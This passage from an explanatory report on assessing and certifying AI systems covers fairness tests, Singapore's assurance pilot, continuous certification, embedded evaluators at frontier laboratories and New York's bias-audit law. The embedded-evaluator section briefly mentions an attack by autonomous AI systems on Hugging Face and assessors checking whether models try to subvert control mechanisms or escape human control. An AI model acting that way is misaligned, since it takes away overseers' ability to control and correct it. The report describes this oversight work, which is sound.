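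The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The researchers added a third source of images and removed half of the calm faces, so the two versions were tested on different sets of images. The rebuilt network may not have been a faithful copy either, since their earlier paper reports 15,640 parameters for the original, about nine times as many.

The main obstacle to testing fairness was that the images came without any information about the people in them. The researchers labelled the images using FairFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a photo. This made a fairness test possible, but FairFace's mistakes carry over into the results.

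The improved network was correct for 69.8% of female faces and 66.2% of male faces. Accuracy by race ranged from nearly 70% for Caucasian faces to 62% for African-American ones, a gap of 7.85 percentage points. Accuracy was 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, more than 22 points below the younger groups. The researchers couldn't find more training images of older people and argued that this age group is not the installation's main audience. They still concluded that the gaps were acceptable in every category they tested.

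Another assessor could have failed the network on the same figures. The researchers set a minimum accuracy of 60% and accepted a racial gap of 7.85 points without deriving either limit. They also accepted 54.9% accuracy on blurred images, which is below their minimum, because whoever runs the installation can keep the camera in focus. These decisions may be sensible for an art installation, but they were made by the people who built the network and wanted to see whether it could pass.

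The pass covers only reliability and fairness. The researchers had also rated autonomy and data protection as medium risks but ran out of time to assess them, so they did not examine how the installation handles live images of visitors' faces. The catalogue's final step, weighing all the results together, was therefore incomplete.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* acknowledges that the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard and that completing it does not replace the AI Act's assessment procedure. A provider would first have to check that the intended use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes. If the use is permitted, the provider would still have to meet the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

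Waxnegger and Kowald work for Know Center, an Austrian research company. According to its *TrustworthyAI Initial Information 2026* (2026), the company offers certification for AI tools, services, systems and models that have already been assessed in a research or prototype phase. It therefore has an interest in showing that such assessments are useful, although the two papers report many difficulties.

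### Two tools in large organisations

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Carnegie Mellon researchers Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues assessed two systems that organisations had built for their own work. One tags business documents at a large private firm, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance.

They interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. Their method also calls for the data, the source code, the models and any documentation. They then graded each stage, from the decision to use AI to monitoring in operation, as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for how the team worked and another for the result. These grades can differ, for example if a team consulted everyone about how a tool would fit into their work but still produced one that nobody can use.

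The overall grade has four levels, and the lowest is for inadequate access. This rule is useful because a company that withholds its data still gets a grade, and readers can tell from the grade that the assessors didn't have enough access to judge the system.

Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the method finds problems specific to a system and works in different organisations. The evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They developed the grading criteria while assessing the document tool and refined their interview questions before moving to the housing tool, so the first assessment helped develop the method as well as test it. The firm had already taken the document tool out of service, so recommendations could no longer improve it. The housing tool was still in testing, which is a better time for an assessment. The interviewees included three of its users, but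 none of the people whose housing depended on it.

The research team also asked six outside experts, whom it found through its professional network or referrals, to judge how usable and effective the method was likely to be. The experts based their judgments on a ten-minute presentation. This is a reasonable way to find obvious gaps, but nobody outside the team has yet shown that they can apply the method and reach the same grades.

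Kim and colleagues also use "third-party" more loosely than ISO does, to mean people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A separate department of the same company could qualify under their definition, but ISO would call its assessment first-party.

### Singapore's pilot

The largest trial so far took place in Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Some organisations chose their own tester, and the foundation matched the others with one.

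Each application had to use at least one language model or a model that also handles images or sound. It also had to be in use or intended for use, so demonstrations did not qualify. An outside firm had to test the whole application, including the software and data around the model. Sixteen of the 17 were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff, and in 12 cases the workflow involved a person.

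With no common catalogue of risks, each organisation named the ones it cared about most, and the tester designed measures for some of them. Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, followed by breaches of sector rules and harmful content. The testers didn't have time to assess every risk the organisations considered a high priority.

One of the applications, MIND Interview's tool for screening and evaluating job candidates, closely resembles the CV screener. The testing firm Fairly examined it for bias using impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group, like the 18% divided by 22% in the earlier example. Combining sex and race can reveal a disadvantage for, say, women of one ethnic group that does not show up in the separate averages, but it leaves fewer people in each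 group.

The testing firm SoftServe assessed a Changi General Hospital application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends follow-up according to an American guideline. SoftServe first compared the application's final summaries with a medical expert's version. It then added two checks inside the application. The first compared the facts that the model had extracted with the correct facts. The second ran the extracted facts through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the developers know which step to repair. Both added checks used ordinary scripts, so they didn't depend on another language model's judgement.

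The hospital's case also shows why a standard quality score can mislead. Such a score may weight every fact in a summary equally, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps is useless even if the rest is good. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) suggests automatically sending low-confidence cases to a person and showing the source text beside each fact so that doctors can check it faster.

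Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported in 13 of the 17 cases. Testers rarely used public benchmarks except for general risks such as toxic content, because none covers a company's internal documents. Instead, they wrote new questions, generated them with language models or simulated unusual users. Even the hospital, which had historical records, needed experts to relabel them. Confidentiality hindered testing in five cases, sometimes by limiting access to the application itself. In three cases, testers struggled because the same input did not always produce the same output.

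Fourteen testers used a language model as a judge, and human reviewers checked results in 13 cases. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC warns in the report that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same model family as the application, although PwC hadn't seen this in its own assessments. Most testers calibrated their automated judges against human experts. The foundation found that organisations underestimate how much expert time this takes.

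Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds of hours. Planning took much of that time, so most ran only a few hundred test cases. If no case fails, that is enough to rule out failure rates above roughly 1%. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,100 independent prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, writes in the report that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would have only a 63% chance of producing even one such failure.

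The organisers chose not to ask for the test results, which probably made it easier to recruit companies. As a result, AI Verify Foundation can describe how the firms tested but cannot say how many of the 17 applications had serious defects.

The pilot also did not establish whether two testers would reach the same result on the same system. Ten testers used their own proprietary platforms, and some did not want to reveal their methods. Two testers examined Changi Airport's chatbot, but in different ways. PRISM Eval attacked it to provoke harmful content, while Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of ordinary users. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants wanted standards that would give the same outcome when two testers examine the same system, as well as accreditation for testing firms, which Singapore has since decided to offer. Some of these requests came from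 testing firms that would benefit commercially, but buyers also have reason to want comparable results.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD. It continues to connect organisations with testers, and aims to inform testing standards and build a market for testing services. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the sandbox follows eleven governance principles, which the organisers have mapped to frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001. The accompanying starter kit for testers initially covered invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack, but not unfair bias, the main risk for MIND Interview's tool.

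One of the testing firms, Resaro, has proposed replacing pass-or-fail results with a five-level scale for each quality that matters in a given use. Its report includes cases connected with the pilot, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. A scale gives a buyer more information than a single verdict, but somebody still has to decide which level is good enough for, say, a hospital.

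### A software prototype and a hospital trial

If experts are scarce, software could do part of their work. *Navigating AI Conformity* (von Zahn et al., 2025) describes a prototype tool that partly automates the assessment of fairness, explainability and performance. Von Zahn and colleagues based the tool's design on principles they drew from interviews with experts. The tool is also meant to help the owner of an AI system explain the results to outsiders such as regulators.

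Five focus groups then evaluated the prototype. In a survey after two of the sessions, participants rated the design principles 2.6 out of 3 on average for necessity and 2.3 for how well the prototype implemented them. These ratings are encouraging for the designers, but they measure practitioners' opinions of the tool. They don't show how many defects it would find in a working system or whether it would miss any that a human assessor would catch.

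Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has tested medical AI in a programme called AI Airlock. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, testers entered information or questions into a product, checked its responses and inspected its internal workings. In real-world settings such as hospitals, the AI ran alongside doctors on real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients.

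This arrangement lets assessors see how a product performs with real records and hospital routines without putting anyone at risk, but they can't see what doctors would do with the output. A doctor might notice a wrong recommendation or might follow it, and the effect on patients depends on which happens. The MHRA also used the trials to look for gaps in its own rules. It considers the existing framework for medical technology a strong foundation, but one not designed for some characteristics of AI.

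### Drawing conclusions from volunteers

A single case is enough to show that an assessment is feasible and can find a defect. Assessors don't need a control group to find that EmoPy's developers never defined fairness, or that the improved network does badly on older faces.

A small test of one application takes no more working time than an audit of the organisation behind it. Tests in Singapore typically took 50 to 100 hours, or about 6 to 12 eight-hour days, including the client's time. By Sensiba's figures, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of an AI producer with 40 people working on AI takes 8.5 auditor days, not counting the client's time.

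It is much harder to say how common defects are. The organisations in Singapore volunteered, and those that expected embarrassing results had good reason not to. Autischer and colleagues chose their system partly because it was well documented, and still found gaps. Defects may well be more common in systems that nobody has offered for assessment, but these trials can't show by how much.

The trials also can't show that assessment reduces harm, because none of them compared assessed systems with similar unassessed ones. Kim and colleagues write that a true test of their method would be a randomised study over several years, in which assessors return to see whether the systems have improved. Singapore's sandbox could provide one. If more organisations apply than it has testers for, the organisers could allocate places by lottery and, a year later, compare complaints and failures between the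 organisations that got a place and those that didn't. They would have to ask for the results, which they didn't do before.

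## Assessment inside the development process

Most of these trial assessments looked at a system once. The vendor of the CV screener retrains its model every month, so a four-week assessment of version 3.2 would end about when version 3.3 went on sale. To keep the assessment from falling a version behind, the vendor can run most of the checks itself each time it builds a new version, while an outside body verifies that the checks are sound and that the vendor runs them.

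The idea is older than the AI Act. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), Mökander, Axente and colleagues read the first draft of the Act as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, with an assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards. They urged lawmakers to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria. Engineers still have that problem. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, earlier work defined values such as fairness and transparency but gave engineers little guidance on how to implement, verify or audit them in a running system.

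### From a requirement to a release

The vendor first needs requirements that a computer can check. The vendor replaces "treats women and men fairly" with an entry in a file kept beside its source code. The entry names the quantity to measure (the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates), the test data, the limit (five percentage points), the decision rule and the consequence of a failure.

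*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such entries. It extends OSCAL, a format that the US standards institute NIST developed for describing security controls so that software can read them. A failed check can have one of three consequences: "monitor" only records the result, "warn" alerts staff, and "block" stops the build, the automated process that turns code and data into a finished version. Other fields record the risk that the check addresses and the reason for the chosen limit, so an auditor who asks why the limit is five points should find an explanation, though it may be a weak one.

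The vendor also has to know exactly what it tested. It gives every dataset and model a version number and records a hash of each, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single application in the test set changes the hash. An auditor can compare the hash of the tested model with the hash of the model on the vendor's servers. If they differ, customers are not using the model the vendor tested.

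Each build then produces an evidence file, so nobody has to reconstruct the evidence before an audit. For version 3.3, the file might contain the hashes, a list of the software components, the measured gap with its uncertainty, and how many name pairs the vendor tested and how many failed.

Before release, a program compares the results with the limits. A person judges anything the program can't, such as whether recruiters understand the explanation beside each score. That person's bonus should preferably not depend on the release date. If managers can override a failed check, the evidence file has to record that too.

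All of this is still first-party assessment. An outside assessor can make it more credible by picking several builds, including some that the vendor never released, and rerunning tests with applications the vendor has not seen. The rerun matters because an evidence file can be complete and correctly formatted but still wrong. If the vendor's program counts every applicant with a missing entry for sex as a man, the gap reported for every build will be wrong, and reading more evidence files won't reveal the mistake.

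After release, the vendor monitors shortlisting rates, complaints, and how often recruiters overrule the ranking. A result outside its limit triggers a reassessment. If a monthly check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a tool with nothing wrong has a 46% chance of at least one alarm over a year (1 − 0.95^12). It therefore makes sense to respond to most alarms with an investigation rather than an immediate withdrawal of the product. The vendor also can't learn from monitoring how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so some errors will never show up in its figures.

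### Which changes reopen which checks

Repeating every check for every release would waste effort, but deciding which checks to skip takes some care. The table shows five hypothetical changes to the CV screener.

| Release | What changes | Checks to repeat | Evidence the vendor can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.1 | New layout of the recruiter's screen | Whether each score appears beside the right applicant; whether recruiters still notice the override button | All tests of the model, which has the same hash |
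| 3.2.2 | New software for converting PDFs to text | Shortlisting gap and name pairs, starting from the original PDFs | Inspection of the training data; screen tests |
| 3.3 | Model retrained on last month's applications | Inspection of the new data; all model tests, with fresh applications | Screen tests |
| 4.0 | Different underlying language model | All technical checks; the risk assessment; the monitoring limits | Most of the audit of the management system |
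| 4.0, new use | None in the software, but employers now use it to choose staff for promotion | Risk and impact assessments; model tests on personnel files | Proof that the software itself is unchanged |

The change to the PDF converter can alter the text of every application, and therefore every score, even though it looks like a minor repair. The change in the last row is easy to miss because, if the vendor's release software only reacts to changed files, it will not reopen anything, even though the tool now makes a new kind of decision about different people.

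Something similar happens if the vendor rents its language model from another company, which can update the model without any change to the vendor's files. The vendor can ask for a fixed version in its contract, and can run a small set of test applications every day to see whether the scores change.

### Retesting until something passes

Frequent testing creates a danger of its own. A model that fails on 1% of name pairs has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-pair test. Suppose the vendor makes some small change that doesn't help, tests again with new pairs, and continues until it has made ten attempts. The chance that this inadequate model passes at least once is

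1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

This can happen even when the vendor is honest. A team that trains ten candidate models, tests them all and releases one that passed has done the same thing, and may consider it careful engineering.

Forbidding second attempts would be unfair to good products, some of which will fail the first time by bad luck.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes |
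|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 93% |
| 3 | 14% | 98% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost 100% |

A limit of two attempts looks like a reasonable compromise. After a second failure, the assessor could ask the vendor to find the cause and show what it changed before testing again. Alternatively, the scheme can allow ten attempts but require 528 clean pairs in each instead of 299, which keeps the inadequate model's chance of passing at least once at about 5%.

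These figures assume fresh pairs each time, and reusing the same pairs can be much worse. If the model fails on three of the 299 pairs and the laboratory tells the vendor which three, the vendor can correct those cases and pass the next test. Applicants would hardly benefit, because the model would still fail on roughly 1% of untested pairs.

Restricting feedback helps with this. The laboratory might report only a pass or a fail, or say that the failures mostly involved nursing jobs without showing the applications. Engineers need details to fix errors, so the vendor should have its own development set, where it can examine every error, while the laboratory keeps a separate set for the verdict. Even a pass or fail reveals a little information each time, so the laboratory still has to replace its set occasionally. The laboratory should also see the record of every attempt, including the failed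 ones, because without it a buyer can't tell whether a system passed on its first attempt or its tenth.

### How approval survives change

Under the AI Act, a provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation are not substantial modifications.

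The vendor of the CV screener could therefore document its monthly retraining, including the permitted data sources, the tests and the limits, and release version 3.3 without a new assessment. Using the tool for promotions is a new purpose, so that would need a new assessment. Version 4.0 probably would too, unless the vendor had planned for that particular replacement. An employer that substantially modifies the tool, perhaps by retraining it on its own staff records, takes over the legal duties of a provider.

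A plan such as "we may improve the model from time to time" determines almost nothing in advance. But the vendor uses internal control, so it judges for itself whether its plan is specific enough and whether a change falls within it. An authority might disagree later, when the new version is already ranking applicants.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans before a medical device goes on sale. The manufacturer submits what is called a predetermined change control plan with its application to market the device. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled software two years later.

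The plan first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol then sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance criteria and distribute the update. Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. It can't release an update under the plan if the update misses the acceptance criteria.

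The FDA's approach suits software that needs regular improvement, because the regulator reviews the method once instead of reviewing every update. It also relies heavily on good acceptance criteria. Suppose the CV screener's plan allowed the gap to widen by up to half a point with each monthly release. Every release could pass while the gap grew from two points to eight in a year. A fixed limit on the gap prevents this, as does comparing each new version with the one originally approved.

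### Prototypes of continuous certification

A certificate could also change status as the product changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI companies, describes "live certification", in which the auditor keeps a current record of the assumptions behind a certificate. When something material changes, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. The proposal notes that nobody agrees on what should trigger recertification, including how large a change in a model's capabilities has to be. AI auditors have no equivalent of the thresholds that financial auditors use to decide which errors are large enough to matter.

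*R-BED* (2026) proposes a similar cycle with expiring approvals, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges and reassessment after certain events. It describes its intervals and thresholds as illustrative, and the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring as a hypothesis. It also warns that meeting its authorisation rules shows only that the records are in order, not that the system is safe.

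Cloud computing is further along, with the European projects EU-SEC and MEDINA having built prototypes that collect and assess evidence automatically instead of relying on an annual audit. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) regards them as proof that continuous certification is feasible, but finds that researchers have paid little attention to how to derive the metrics from the requirements. Deriving metrics is probably harder for AI, because a program can check whether a cloud service encrypts its storage but can't look up what counts as a fair ranking.

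Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built prototype software that runs alongside model training to produce evidence for AI systems. It records hashes and software components, runs checks and writes the results in the OSCAL format. They tried it on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. For the credit-scoring model, which used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the software ran three checks before training and two after.

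The files met NIST's technical specification for the format. The trained model had an accuracy of 79.5%, above the minimum of 70%, and the difference between women and men was 1.2 percentage points, well below the limit of ten. A comparison of age groups failed, with a ratio of 0.286 against a required 0.50. Under the "block" setting, training would have stopped there. In the demonstration, the process continued, the model was corrected for gender only, and the age problem remained an open item in the file.

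The results table and the text give different figures for the gender check on the training data, which makes it more revealing than the age failure. The table gives a ratio of 0.818, above the minimum of 0.80. The text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. Because 30% of applicants in this dataset are bad credit risks, those rates must be the shares of women and men with bad credit. The shares with good credit give a ratio of about 0.90, which passes. The file would be valid whether it recorded a pass or a fail.

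Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have shown that a training run can produce structured evidence automatically. They did not measure whether auditors work faster or find more defects with this evidence. The first author works for Venturalítica, which develops the software, so a trial by an independent assessment body would be a useful next step.

### How close an assessor may get

An assessor that follows development for months will see problems that an annual visitor misses, but it will also be tempted to help the vendor. If a certifier designed the vendor's release procedure and audited it a year later, reporting a flaw would mean criticising its own work and possibly admitting that it had sold bad advice. The ban on advising clients prevents this conflict of interest. When an individual auditor has advised a client, ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises waiting at least two years before auditing that client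 as a way to reduce the threat to impartiality.

During development, it can be hard to separate assessing a product from helping to design it. An assessor may report that version 3.3 failed the requirement on shortlisting rates and show the evidence. If it recommends a particular way of rebalancing the training data, it has started to design the product. Restricting feedback protects the assessor's independence as well as the test set.

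A credible assessor can come from inside the company. As Jacobs and colleagues note, some of the EU's standard procedures for products involve either a notified body or an accredited in-house body. The 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product laws allows the in-house option in four variants of modules A and C, under strict conditions. The in-house body must be an identifiable part of the company, with reporting lines that protect its impartiality. It may not take part in designing, making, selling, operating or maintaining the products it assesses, and it may work only for its own company. A national accreditation body must accredit it.

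A manufacturer's test laboratory can meet those conditions, but an engineer who both trains and tests the model can't. The AI Act's procedures do not offer this option, since Annex VII requires a notified body and internal control requires no separate body. The vendor of the CV screener could still voluntarily seek accreditation for its laboratory. That would give buyers a reason to trust its measurements, although the vendor would still pay the laboratory's staff.

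### Buyers, contracts and insurers

The law does not require an outside assessment for most AI systems, but a customer might. The American government's FedRAMP programme authorises cloud services for federal agencies, and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report that it requires vendors to use OSCAL, a machine-readable format. A company that wants to sell cloud services to those agencies therefore has to produce its evidence in that format.

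A private buyer can write similar conditions into a contract. An employer might require the vendor to deliver the evidence file before switching on a new version, give 30 days' notice of a new language model, and let an auditor inspect failed builds. The AI Act sets no limit for the shortlisting gap, but the employer could set its own. An employer needs some bargaining power to get these terms. A supermarket chain could probably obtain them, but a dentist's practice that buys the tool online will have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

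Insurers usually ask about changes when a policy comes up for renewal, which creates a recurring deadline. In 2025 an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that it links to insurance. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. A certificate lasts one year and requires technical tests at least every three months, while surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001 are annual.

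An insurer has good reason to care whether the tests are useful, since it pays when an insured agent causes a covered loss. It will care less about damage the policy excludes, or harm to people who never make a claim. For example, an applicant whom the CV screener unfairly ranks 21st will probably not find out. Showing whether certified agents cause fewer losses than comparable uncertified agents will take years of claims.

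### Assessors inside frontier laboratories

Companies that build the most advanced AI models often use them internally long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some risks. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which it traces to a much earlier stage of development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and nobody can discover that by questioning the finished model. Apollo Research wants to do embedded evaluation itself, but the argument is sound.

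In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic expects evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors.

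A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo Research will assess, including that training did not reward subversion. Assessing these claims resembles what ISO calls validation. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access.

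Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be valuable, but a certifier that helped a client improve its product in this way could not certify the product afterwards.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and with an accredited audit of an AI management system.

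| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Accredited certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk assessors | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Whatever the audit needs; no audit if the client withholds too much |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's internal tests of model alignment | The client proposes it; the certifier checks that it leaves out nothing significant |
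| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Rarely arises, because the audit report is confidential |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report, but may not publish results about internal-only models | Only the certificate's status and scope |
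| Check on the assessor | No accreditation body | No accreditation body | An accreditation body |

The embedded assessors can tell the public much more than a certifier can. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who found a worrying weakness at an AI company would put it in a report that outsiders never see. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and how any restrictions affected its conclusions. The unredacted version of its report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum.

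The assessors have less freedom in other respects. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's embedded staff in advance, whereas the client of an accredited certifier can object to particular auditors but does not choose the team. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive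 conversation. The team can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, but Apollo Research may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Redaction has already affected the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The terms Anthropic announced in October allow redactions in preset categories, but for this assessment it could redact any non-public information. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement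 about the redacted material.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make the two companies harder to compare. Accredited certifiers regularly audit competitors and rely on confidentiality rules to protect each company's secrets.

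Some critics doubt that these assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace.

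METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is evidence that METR doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes, but it doesn't show that METR has any authority over the company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them.

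Accrediting evaluators would solve only part of the problem, because an accreditation body needs a defined activity and a recognised method to check them against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra concludes that the evidence should be public so that other people can develop the standards. This would speed up work on methods, but companies want to keep the most informative evidence secret.

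Governments could change who sets the terms for embedded evaluators. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments might support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Transluce is due to begin six weeks at OpenAI in early December. The two organisations intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not yet agreed on the details.

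## Records from required audits and reviews of algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring software that employers use. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Several research teams and a state auditor have since examined what employers published and how the city enforced the law.

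### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. They must get a bias audit each year from an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The auditor doesn't need accreditation. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job posting.

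These duties fall on the employer even if it rents the tool, because a city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. So an employer that uses the CV screener would have to commission an audit of a model that the employer and its auditor may both be unable to inspect.

In practice, the employer also decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that interviews whoever its CV screener ranks highest would therefore need an audit, while one that uses the same software but treats the ranking as one consideration among several would not.

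### The impact ratio

Despite its name, a bias audit is closer to what ISO calls testing than to an audit of a management system. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects in each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor then compares these selection rates using impact ratios, as the testing firm Fairly did in Singapore. If the CV screener shortlists 18% of women and 25% of men, the impact ratio for women is

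0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences in which applicants recruiters consider. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If recruiters look only at the top 200 scorers, and those are 60 women and 140 men, they consider 12% of the women and 28% of the men, a ratio of 0.43.

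American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a guideline, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.4 and still comply. Disclosure is supposed to lead applicants to avoid unfair tools and employers to look for better ones, while other laws deal with discrimination itself. In ISO's terms, the law specifies a measurement but no requirement for the tool to meet, so the audit can't end in a pass or a fail unless the auditor invents a threshold.

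A fixed limit would also need a rule for small samples. An approximate 95% range for the ratio comes from the standard error of its logarithm. With 100 women and 100 men, this is

√(0.82 / 18 + 0.75 / 25) ≈ 0.275.

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.72 and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.23, so the CV screener might be heavily biased against women or might slightly favour them.

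| Applicants in each group | Women and men shortlisted | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 and 25 | 0.72 | 0.42–1.23 |
| 500 | 90 and 125 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.92 |
| 2,500 | 450 and 625 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.80 |

A standard significance test can find that the two rates differ with about 265 applicants in each group. Showing that the true ratio is below 0.8 takes slightly more than 5,000 applicants in total, because at 5,000 the upper end of the range is still 0.802 before rounding.

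The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is an odd threshold, because uncertainty depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the data. An auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people from a dataset of 100,000, but would have to publish a ratio for a group of six in a dataset of 200.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

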